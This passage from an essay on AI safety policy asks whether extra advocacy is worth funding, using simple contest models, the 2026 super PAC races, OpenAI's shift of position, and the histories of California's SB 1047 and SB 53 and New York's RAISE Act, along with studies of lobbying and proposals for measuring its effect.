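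His ratio can't establish this unless we also assume how much each kind of work matters. Suppose progress is proportional to √(researchers × advocates), so that both matter equally. The next advocate is then worth 3.6 times as much as the next researcher, because there are 3.6 times fewer advocates. If research instead has three quarters of the weight, so that progress depends on researchers^0.75 × advocates^0.25, the next advocate is worth only 1.2 times as much. If the weight on research rises to 78%, the existing ratio is exactly right.

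Green-Lowe would reply that research deserves far less than 78%, because a paper achieves nothing until somebody takes it to a legislator. In 2024 and 2025, he found that several congressional offices didn't know basic facts about AI, for example that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers' staff. A few more conversations could fix that. But the Senate talks of September 2026 stalled over what the bill should contain. Another general advocate for AI safety would not have resolved that disagreement, though someone with a compromise text might have helped.

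Even repetition can be worth funding if it comes from independent people. The head of CeSIA wants funders to stop treating overlap as a reason to reject a grant. Colleagues had told him several times that somebody was already covering an institution, and he then found that the coverage consisted of one talk in 2023.

Repetition could raise the value of extra effort. Suppose an official takes a risk seriously only after hearing about it from three independent people, and each advocate has a 50% chance of getting a meeting. The first two advocates can't persuade the official, however good they are. The third adds 13 percentage points to the chance of success, and the fourth and fifth add 19 points each. After that the returns fall, and the tenth adds only 4 points. A funder who judged this work by its first two advocates would stop just before another advocate could make success possible.

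This argument depends on the official seeing the advocates as independent. If one foundation pays all ten, or if several take money from Anthropic, the official may treat their views as a single opinion. A new ally with no connection to the existing safety groups, such as a bank regulator or a trade union, could therefore be more valuable than an equally skilled person at another think tank.

### When opponents arrive

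The effect of opponents on the value of extra effort is less obvious. 80,000 Hours argued in 2024 that companies had begun to fight useful rules, so the rules needed more defenders. But company opposition could equally make extra effort less valuable, because each defender has less chance of winning. A simple model shows when each argument is right.

Let a be the effort in favour of a bill and b the effort against it. Suppose the bill's chance of passing is a/(a + b), the share of all effort that supporters contribute. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. The value of one more unit of support is the slope of that chance with respect to a, which is b/(a + b)². The table keeps a at 50 and varies b. The last column uses a variation on this model, which is explained below.

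| Opposing effort (b) | Chance of passing | Value of one more unit of support | Value if inertia adds 50 to the resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.0028 | 0.0050 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.0032 | 0.0028 |

When opponents are weak, the bill will probably pass and another supporter changes little. As opposition grows from 10 to 50, the result becomes less certain and the value of another supporter nearly doubles. The value peaks at that point, where the two sides are equal, and falls once opponents gain the lead, so 80,000 Hours' argument holds only while supporters are still ahead.

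In this model, more support always lowers the value of the next supporter. With opposition fixed at 50, that value falls from 0.0139 to 0.0050 as support grows from 10 to 50. If the two sides are equal and grow together, the chance of passing stays at one half, but the value of another supporter falls in proportion, from 0.025 with 10 on each side to 0.005 with 50 on each side. Growth on both sides looks much like what happened between 2023 and 2026. Anyone who cites the new opposition as a reason to hire more advocates should also count the allies who arrived at the same time.

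### Where the contest model misleads

Most bills fail without anyone fighting them, because Congress runs out of time or interest, but the model gives even the smallest campaign a 100% chance when it has no opponents. To account for this, the last column of the table adds a fixed amount of inertia to the opposition. If inertia is set at 50, equal to the supporters' whole effort, new opponents only reduce the value of extra support, slowly at first and then faster. Opponents can therefore make extra support more valuable only for bills that would otherwise be likely to pass.

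The model also represents a bill as a single contest, but a federal law in the United States has to get through committees, both houses and the president. If there were four such stages and a bill had a 50% chance of getting through each, its overall chance would be about 6%. A supporter who raised the chance at one stage by half a percentage point would raise the overall chance by about 0.06 percentage points, an eighth as much.

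When one stage is much harder than the others, where supporters work matters more than how many there are. Suppose one of the four chances is 5% instead of 50%. Raising that chance by half a percentage point still adds 0.06 points to the overall chance, but raising any of the other three by the same amount adds only 0.006. Advocates who worked on the Senate in September 2026 faced this problem, since the Speaker of the House and the president both opposed any law. Since the midterms, getting the president's signature has probably become the hardest stage, and few safety groups have any special influence there.

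Opponents can stop a bill by blocking it at a single point, so a unit of opposition may also be worth more than a unit of support. And different kinds of effort can't simply be added together. The Anthropic researcher's resignation cost no foundation anything, and it did more for the Senate talks than most well-funded campaigns could have.

Finally, the model assumes that opposition always works against the bill, but Leading the Future seems to have helped its opponents raise money. Hashim and Irwin write that its founders underestimated how much safety donors, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, would give to oppose it. If spending against a bill attracts a similar amount in support of it, a safety funder may do better to wait and see who else contributes before committing its own money.

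### OpenAI changes its position

Some of the most important new actors were existing ones that changed sides. OpenAI, which had favoured federal licensing in 2023, opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, then helped found Leading the Future, which spent most of 2026 campaigning for light regulation. Yet on September 9, 2026, he published *The AI policy window is open*, in which he asks for binding rules before Congress adjourns.

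Lehane wants federal law to require testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. He also wants governments to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, and to agree on when developers should slow down or stop. Another proposal would make companies promptly notify anyone whose systems their models break into during development or testing.

He restricts these demands in ways that suit OpenAI but are also defensible. He wants the rules to cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and not to be used to regulate open models indirectly. The essay doesn't mention licensing or developer liability for harm, though the strongest of the December proposals in Congress include one or the other.

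OpenAI also endorsed four California bills. One creates a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, another sets standards for AI auditors, a third protects children who use companion chatbots, and the fourth makes DNA synthesis companies screen orders. Lehane admits that OpenAI had previously not endorsed some of the four, though he doesn't identify which, and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

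OpenAI gave up little by endorsing these bills. All four had already passed the legislature and were headed to the governor, so its support came too late to affect the votes. The screening bill would also mainly burden DNA companies, not AI developers. Still, a company that wanted to stop the bills could have lobbied for a veto, as opponents of SB 1047 successfully did.

People with different interests explain the change differently. OpenAI credits its models' growing abilities. Carson in effect credits himself. In an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group, he says that pressure from super PACs affiliated with Public First led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He has a reason to make this claim because he needs donors for the next election.

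Hashim thinks AI companies are protecting themselves politically because they don't want to upset Congress and expect that a Democrat may become president in 2029. Hashim and Irwin also report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Employees therefore had some power over the company's political activity, though the withdrawal became public only after Lehane's essay.

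Critics have another reason for doubt. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees a month after the essay, and that one of them said it was for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. This is one side's account of a workplace dispute, so it is weak evidence.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that by mid-September the leaders of all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI's, had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. An explanation that applies only to OpenAI, such as staff anger at Brockman, therefore can't account for the whole shift. The summer's incidents, the models' growing abilities and the approaching election affected every company. The evidence so far doesn't distinguish between these causes, and all of them may have contributed.

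For other advocates, a company's motive matters mainly because it affects how long its support will last. A company that changed its mind because models became more capable should keep its new position as they improve further. One that was responding to an election may change back after the next one.

The contest model shows why a company that stops opposing a bill has a different effect from one that starts supporting it. Suppose supporters have 50 units of effort and opponents have 200, including 50 from one company.

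- If the company fights the bill, the chance of passing is 20% and another supporter adds 0.0032.
- If it merely stops fighting, the chance rises to 25% and another supporter adds 0.0038.
- If it puts its 50 units behind the bill, the chance rises to 40% but another supporter adds only 0.0024.

Safety advocates should welcome a company's support for a measure they favor, even though it makes their own next dollar on that measure less valuable. They could then move money to measures the company doesn't support. If OpenAI really is prepared to lobby for independent assessments, advocates may achieve more by working on liability or approval before release. The danger is that OpenAI's support helps pass a weaker law and satisfies legislators who might otherwise have voted for a stronger one.

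### What the super PACs bought

According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries by July, and one had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. When both networks win more than 90% of the time, the results are better evidence of which candidates they chose than of what their money achieved.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing likely winners, using the example of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, whose methods the AI networks copied. Fairshake reportedly backed winners in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Small donations to candidates who are certain to win raise the success rate and may earn some gratitude, but they don't change who sits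 in Congress.

Competitive races are a better test. The table shows five of the contests on Sataua's list, including the New York primary in June, where the two networks spent more than anywhere else.

| Race | Industry side | Public First network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
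| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz | $0.86 million for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The industry side did badly in November. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, which Hashim called the only competitive race it took part in. That isn't quite right, since Sataua's list also includes Montana and Florida, but the group spent little in those two races. Graham's opponent used the industry's support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

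Public First's record in the table isn't impressive either. Its Republican arm spent three times as much on Singer, who lost, as on Ricketts, who won. Ricketts also had nearly $13.5 million of help from Fairshake, so it's hard to credit his win to Public First's quarter of a million. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans that either side backed lost. The national swing to the Democrats explains that better than anything about AI.

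The newer populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, worked against six and five candidates respectively, and all 11 lost. How much the groups contributed depends on how many of those candidates would have lost anyway. If each had a 90% chance of losing without the ads, all 11 would lose 31% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, it would happen 9% of the time. Tomorrow Together targeted Republicans in an exceptionally good year for Democrats, so its six wins are weak evidence that its ads worked. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the same result but calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

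Even a single result can be hard to score. In the New York primary, Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost to another supporter of regulation. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future opposed him as a warning to others. His supporters outspent it by nearly two to one. Taken literally, the contest model would have given him a 65% chance of winning, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, whom neither network had backed. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". In his victory speech, reported by Fortune (2026), he told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

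Public First got no seat either, despite spending more on Bores than on anyone else. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, or 42% of their total primary spending. Carson calls the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory because it showed how much money the safety movement could raise. That might be true, but he could have said the same after almost any result.

The bigger effect of campaign money may be on politicians who never become targets. White argues that crypto's influence in Congress comes largely from members' fear of its super PACs. Leading the Future hoped to create the same fear. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and Hashim expects members to fear it less now. It had already begun supporting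 people it might once have opposed, including with $200,000 in help for Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the House bill for shutting down dangerous models.

A weaker industry network doesn't necessarily make safety super PACs a good investment. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. Campaigns still thought the subject useful. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned it in its guidance to outside groups in almost half of the key battleground races, mostly to attack Republicans over data centres. If the party will run ads about AI with its own money, a safety donor who pays for more of them duplicates an ally's work. The donor's money may make more difference in safe-seat primaries, where the party stays neutral, although these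 can become very expensive, as the race for New York's 12th District did.

### What data would settle the question

Far more people work on AI policy than in 2022, according to the available counts. But it's unclear whether an extra advocate is now worth more or less, because no one has measured how the newcomers affect each other's work. With better records, researchers could answer at least part of that question.

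A yearly census of AI governance staff would be a good start, with a published method and categories based on how people spend their time rather than their job titles. A trusted outsider could hold the names if organisations want privacy. For industry, researchers could match lobbying disclosures to public statements on particular bills, which would separate supporters from opponents far better than a total of 648 does.

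Researchers could test the argument for repetition by surveying congressional and Commission staff about how many times they had heard about loss of control, from whom, and whether they regarded those people as independent. If the fourth conversation changes minds more often than the first, funders have been wrong to avoid overlap. If most staff have already had ten such conversations, the field is probably close to the point where another adds little.

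OpenAI's change of position is easier to check, because Congress will soon negotiate over actual bill text. The amendments the company requests, whether it still lobbies for a bill that includes liability or approval before release, and Brockman's future donations will all be better evidence of its aims than an essay.

The super PACs' final spending reports for the general election were due on December 3. Researchers can use them to compare close races where a network spent heavily with similar races where it didn't, after adjusting for the national swing. The results won't be precise, because they will rest on a handful of races in one unusual year. The comparison would be much stronger if a network chose some of its 2028 targets at random from a list of equally close races, though it would have to leave some favoured candidates without help.

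## Does extra policy effort change what happens?

Extra money and staff reduce risk only if governments do something they would not have done anyway. Most advocacy groups can describe what they think they achieved, but outsiders can rarely check those claims.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 53. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society groups, unions and AI safety organisations supported it, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. Each of these groups can tell its donors that it helped to pass the law.

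Suppose five groups back a bill and it passes. If all five were needed, each can correctly say the bill would have failed without it, but crediting each with a law would count the same law five times. If any three would have been enough, losing any one group would have made no difference. Giving each group a fifth of the credit may be fair, but it doesn't tell a funder whether the bill would still have passed if one group had lost its grant.

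Advocacy's effect is even harder to measure when a bill is blocked. If a committee chair drops a bad proposal after hearing from an advocate, there is no vote and probably no news story. The chair may never have meant to go ahead with it, and has no reason to say so.

Comparing successful campaigns with failed ones can also mislead, because advocates choose where to work. Their effort will look more effective than it is if they concentrate on bills that are already likely to pass, and less effective if they save it for bills that are likely to fail. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which politicians or voters an advocate contacts, so that those contacted differ from the rest only by chance. Political scientists have run such experiments on several subjects, though not on catastrophic AI risk.

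### Experiments on legislators

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In a Southern state's legislature, a disabled veteran who had once interned there briefed lawmakers in person on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators randomly assigned to him. A staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to another group of legislators. The researchers then checked which legislators had cosponsored each bill.

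The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. The staff member's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for chance differences in the bills each group heard about. The other three experiments took place in a Northern state, where a college lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. These messages didn't work either. In the last experiment, no legislators tweeted, whether or not they had received the message.

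The face-to-face briefings are a better test than the emailed fact sheet, which is a weak form of lobbying, but the briefing experiment was small. Camp and colleagues think legislators are wary of information from someone who wants their support. If so, an AI safety funder might do more by placing technically trained people on legislative staffs than by hiring them as lobbyists. But the lobbyists in these experiments were promoting already drafted bills on familiar subjects. A first conversation about loss of control over AI might have more effect, though nobody has tested this.

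The setting may matter as well. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points. The lobbying worked only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, not when they met in the capitol building.

Campaign donations can at least help people get a meeting. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the members had donated. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when their office had been told. The experiment measured who came to the meeting, not what they did afterwards, so donors could be buying access that changes nothing,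 which would fit with Camp and colleagues' result.

### Experiments on voters

The super PACs of 2026 tried to influence Congress through elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, in which a national organisation canvassed door to door. The 49 experiments tested whether mail, phone calls, visits or advertising changed which candidate people chose.

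When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, the average effect was about zero. The best estimate from the existing experiments was one extra vote for every 800 people contacted, and the most optimistic estimate consistent with them was one for every 175. Contact several months before the election sometimes worked at first, but the effect faded before people voted. Kalla and Broockman think most voters follow their party once a campaign is under way and have already heard the other arguments.

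Campaigns did better when voters couldn't rely on party labels. On ballot measures, contact shifted votes by about 3 percentage points. In primaries the average was about 4.5 points, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. An AI safety donor should therefore expect more from a primary than from advertisements in a general election. There is less evidence on television, where super PACs spend much of their money, than on mail and visits. These experiments also can't measure whether candidates change position to avoid being targeted.

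### What lobbying does in Congress

Companies don't choose at random which federal bills to lobby for, so researchers have to rely on statistical models to estimate lobbying's effect. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, examined 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008. Congress enacted 45 of them. She tracked individual provisions instead of whole bills because a tax credit can fail in one bill and pass in another. The 559 energy companies and associations that reported lobbying spent about $608 million on it over the two years.

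Kang modelled lobbying as a contest in which coalitions for coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy each spend money until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. She estimated that all their lobbying changed a typical policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. Opposing coalitions cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effect. A coalition lobbying alone would have had to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points.

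Lobbying was still profitable because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. A 1.2-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting $500 million is worth $6 million, twice what the lobbying cost. Kang estimates the average return at 137% to 152%. By the same reasoning, a safety funder may find a campaign worth paying for even if it will almost certainly fail, provided the law would prevent enough harm.

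Kang's figures also provide a check on the earlier hypothetical comparison between a $5 million campaign and a research programme. That example assumed the campaign would raise a law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, but at Kang's price, $5 million buys at most 2 points. If the law has almost no chance without the campaign, a 2-point increase makes the research worth two and a half times as much as the campaign. But if ten finished safety methods are waiting for the law, the campaign is still worth more than twice as much as the research.

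That price may be wrong for AI. Lobbyists don't report how much they spend on each policy, so Kang had to infer it from her model, which left out environmental groups. In a later article, she noted that lobbying may also keep policies off the agenda and shape what bills contain, but she left its effect on bills' contents for future research. The fights over the frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026 were often about their contents. Lobbying can also have a much larger effect on a single prominent bill. Economists estimated that it cut the chance of passing the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009 and 2010 by up to 12 percentage points.

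In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues cover a wider range of subjects with a weaker design. They selected 98 issues by asking randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. They then interviewed more than 300 people, identified 214 competing sides and followed each issue for about four years.

Richer sides had almost no advantage. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 47% of the time. The correlation between an organisation's resources and its success was below 0.1 on every measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

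Money may still affect policy. When one side brings in more lobbyists, its rivals often do the same, so the two sides can end up evenly matched however much each has spent. Rich companies also often ally with poorly funded citizens' groups, and allies win or lose together. Existing policy may already reflect what wealthy interests won years earlier. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore can't say what would have happened if one side had spent less.

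After four years, existing policy was still in place on about six in ten of the 98 issues studied, but where it had changed, the change was usually large. On 62 of the issues, people had been lobbying for at least six years. Sides with allies among committee chairs or senior agency officials did somewhat better than others. By this record, it would be normal for an AI safety campaign to have no results after two years.

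### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The AI cases are weaker evidence than any of these studies, because each happened only once. The best documented is California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would have required developers of frontier models to write safety protocols before training began, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. Outside auditors would have checked their work.

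Wiener softened the bill before the final votes. Safe and Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the amendments replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm with a requirement to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American injury law. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

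Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill applied to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts to propose something better. One of the group's leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill and whose AI company had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

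Senator Scott Wiener tried again in February 2025 with SB 53, which at first mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that some supporters of AI safety were disappointed by how little it required. Newsom's experts then published a report that favoured whistleblower protection and more openness about safety practices. Wiener expanded his bill to match, and his office presented it as a way to write into law promises that companies had already made.

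The legislature cut the bill again before passing it. The table compares the main duties.

| Duty on the largest developers | SB 1047 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Undergo independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |

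The late changes also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. They send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office instead. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

Governor Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 don't fully explain why he signed SB 53. Fortune reported that he wanted a future bill to cover only AI used in high-risk settings or for important decisions, but SB 53 applies to models above a size threshold, much as SB 1047 did. He more likely signed because SB 53 imposes lighter duties and a report by his own experts gave him political cover.

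The defeat of SB 1047 does seem to have contributed to the passage of SB 53. The veto led to the expert group, whose report supplied much of the new law's content, and Senator Wiener carried both bills. Anthropic moved from cautious support for the first bill to a public endorsement of the second. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) also describes the law as a narrower successor to SB 1047, and lists the shutdown requirement among the most controversial parts that Wiener left out.

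Some evidence supports Leicht's claim that SB 1047 organised an opposition. Industry lobbyists helped weaken SB 53, and Leading the Future launched the month before Newsom signed it. But these opponents did not stop the bill, and many of them would probably have fought any AI law that imposed real duties.

The outcome changed, and Wiener and his allies very plausibly caused part of the change. How much they caused is less certain, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2025 without the fight over SB 1047. Sixteen companies had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the EU was asking for similar documents, so California might still have required publication a year or two later. SB 1047 may also have made the milder bill look moderate, in which case the campaign for it achieved a good deal even though SB 1047 itself failed.

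### New York's RAISE Act

When Newsom signed SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's RAISE Act might have stood up better to lobbying by AI companies. The New York bill still included a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on removing that ban less than three months later.

The rewritten law is still slightly stronger than California's. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The legislators and advocates behind the bill deserve some credit for these additions, because Hochul started from California's text and didn't need to go beyond it.

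California's law may have both helped and hurt supporters of New York's bill. Without it, Hochul might have vetoed the bill outright, as Newsom had done with SB 1047. But it also gave her a ready compromise that AI companies could accept, and she could tell supporters that New York was joining a common standard. A modest law in one state can therefore make a similar law easier to pass in the next, and a stricter one harder. On this account, the extra effort in New York changed how soon companies report accidents but did not limit what they may release.

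### Does a disclosure law reduce risk?

Brundage thinks these laws have fatal flaws, and he blames industry lobbying for weakening them. He complains that a company's safety policy need not be any good, even in New York, where it has to be detailed but could still be "detailed garbage". Companies also don't have to reveal the full principles they train their models to follow, or how well the models follow them. He says the United States is much closer to having no regulation of frontier AI than most people realise.

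Defenders reply that companies can be held to the promises they publish. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claims to run a safety test but skips it may be breaking the law. Employees who report it have legal protection. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* adds that published policies could help courts decide, after an accident, what counts as reasonable care in the industry. That would partly restore, through lawsuits, the duty that Newsom rejected in SB 1047.

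But according to the same article, with the audits gone, catching a company depends almost entirely on someone inside speaking up. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to write vague policies, since vague commitments are harder to break. A fine of $1 million is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions training a model. Brookings notes that California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lawsuits come after the harm, and while a company could pay for an accident near the bottom of that range, none could pay for a pandemic.

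For now, the two laws mainly add disclosure, and any reduction in risk is probably small. They could matter more as a foundation for later laws. Brundage advises policymakers to build on SB 53 and RAISE, and in 2026 California legislators passed bills on approving independent assessors and setting standards for AI auditors. If those bills lead to compulsory audits, the audit clause that the legislature removed in 2025 will have returned within a few years. People who accepted a weak law first would then deserve part of the credit.

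### The campaign against the moratorium

In 2025 the moratorium on state AI laws threatened all of this work. The campaign against it may have been necessary even though the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough to defeat it.

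One of the most important figures was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Two days before the vote, she agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, on a version that would last five years instead of ten. The next day she withdrew her support because she thought it would still leave children and musicians unprotected. Once the deal collapsed, nearly every senator voted to strike the moratorium, including some who had been willing to accept it.

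AI safety groups campaigned against the moratorium, but so did child safety groups, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The governors and attorneys general were defending their own states' powers, and would probably have opposed it without encouragement from people worried about catastrophic risk. Blackburn's reasons also had little to do with that risk. The wider campaign very plausibly changed the outcome. The safety groups' own contribution could have been anything from nothing to decisive, since they may have helped to recruit some of the other opponents or only signed the same letters.

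This win reduced risk only indirectly, by keeping SB 53 and the RAISE Act possible and letting states propose stricter rules. It is therefore worth at least as much as those two laws. But opponents of a ban have to win every time someone proposes one. Supporters tried again in December 2025 and in the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. If advocates have a 70% chance of defeating each attempt, they have only a 34% chance of defeating three in a row. So a group that helped to win in July 2025 can't claim credit for every state law that follows.

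### ControlAI in Canada

Credit should be easier to assign when hardly anyone else is working on an issue. CeSIA's author credits Samuel Buteau, who worked alone for ControlAI in Canada, with the statement by members of parliament and the hearings on superintelligence. If no other group was asking for these things, Buteau probably changed what happened. The claim is most convincing for the statement, because members of parliament rarely sign one unless someone brings it to them.

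Buteau's effect on the hearings is less certain. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous scientists to warn about AI, both live in Canada, and their warnings had already made the subject well known there. A committee might have taken it up without Buteau, perhaps a year later. The account also comes from another advocate, who used it to argue for more funding for this kind of work.

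None of this has reduced catastrophic risk yet. Canada has not passed a law on superintelligence, and none of the leading frontier companies is headquartered there. The work could still matter if Canada later supports an international agreement, or if its hearings lead other parliaments to hold their own. Because it took only one person's time, even a small chance of either might make it worthwhile. But a funder can't assume that ten more people in Canada would achieve ten times as much, since the members who were easiest to persuade have probably already signed.

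### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is the clearest case of an advocacy group that closed without a major success. It wanted Congress to license the most capable AI systems, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. In about two years, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, which is a lot for a small group but fewer than one for each of the 535 members of Congress. Green-Lowe, its director, estimated that the average congressional staffer could spare 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

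CAIP could point to some small results. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including changes to give a safety office more power and its officials financial independence. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in press releases. Tom Kean, a congressman it had endorsed, later questioned AI companies about their security promises in language similar to CAIP's. But CAIP's staff said they didn't really know whether its work had made a difference.

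The organization ran out of money and closed in 2025. A former employee partly blames funders, saying they set too high a standard for advocacy and prefer research because papers are easier to evaluate. Funders worried that advocacy might make AI safety a partisan issue, or that a weak group would use up the little time officials had for the subject. The same employee was 90% confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding. Someone familiar with that funding gave a best guess of 2.5%.

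Several people who knew the funders thought CAIP's own failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee gave this explanation more weight after hearing it. It also fits the fact that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports a good deal of AI safety work, had funded CAIP and other advocacy groups.

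The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether advocacy works. A better-run group might have achieved more, as might CAIP itself if it had survived until Mythos. In December 2026 members of Congress proposed licensing, developer liability and emergency powers, all of which CAIP had put in its model bill. The proposals may reflect CAIP's influence, but many other people had suggested the same measures, including Altman and Muehlhauser in 2023, and nobody has shown that any of the new text came from CAIP. On the evidence so far, CAIP probably caused changes to a few drafts and had no measurable effect on risk.

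### How a funder could measure this better

A funder could start by having an advocacy group choose some of its meetings by lottery. The group would list the congressional offices it wants to brief, meet a random half of them this spring and leave the rest until autumn. In the summer, researchers would compare how many members of Congress in each half had cosponsored a testing bill or asked at a hearing about loss of control. Advocates could leave committee chairs and party leaders out of the lottery, since they can't ignore them for six months.

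Congress is too small for this method to detect modest effects. Suppose 10% of members would support the bill without a briefing. If a briefing adds 10 percentage points, researchers need about 200 members in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If it adds 4 points, as the staff member's briefings did in the Southern experiment, they need about 1,000 in each group, and Congress has only 535 members. They could get more data by testing several bills at once or by including state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members. Members also talk to one another, so a successful briefing might influence the comparison group and make the effect look smaller than it was.

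Lotteries won't work for a campaign aimed at one governor, but a funder could ask independent forecasters beforehand how likely the bill is to pass with and without the grant. One result would prove very little, but a funder with many grants could compare the forecasts with what happened. If 50 bills each have a 20% chance of passing without grants, about 10 should pass, compared with about 15 if grants raise each chance to 30%. Luck alone would often move the total by three, so even 50 campaigns would give only a rough answer, and few funders will have that many.

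A bill's text can provide better evidence of who influenced it. Kang used software to find similar provisions in different energy bills, and researchers could use the same method to compare bills with advocates' drafts. If a bill repeated unusual wording that CAIP had published first, researchers would have a reason to ask the staff who wrote the bill where the wording came from. Interviewers should ask open questions, such as what changed the member's mind, before naming any group. They should also talk to opponents, who have less reason to flatter the advocates.

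These methods measure influence, but a law can pass without making anyone safer. 80,000 Hours warns people who go into government that they may never know whether a policy they helped enact was beneficial. For SB 53, researchers could at least check whether companies behave differently. Outside experts could score each company's safety policies from before and after January 2026 without knowing which came first. They could also ask employees whether any test, delay or security measure exists because of the law. For companies that sell models in the EU, its rules could also explain a change, so a change made only for the American market would be stronger evidence of SB 53's effect.

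Funders should also keep records of campaigns that fail. If each grantee wrote down at the start which decision it hoped to change, by when and through whom, it could not later pick whichever success looked best. Funders could then estimate an average return across all groups, including those like CAIP as well as the sponsors of SB 53, instead of only those that succeeded.
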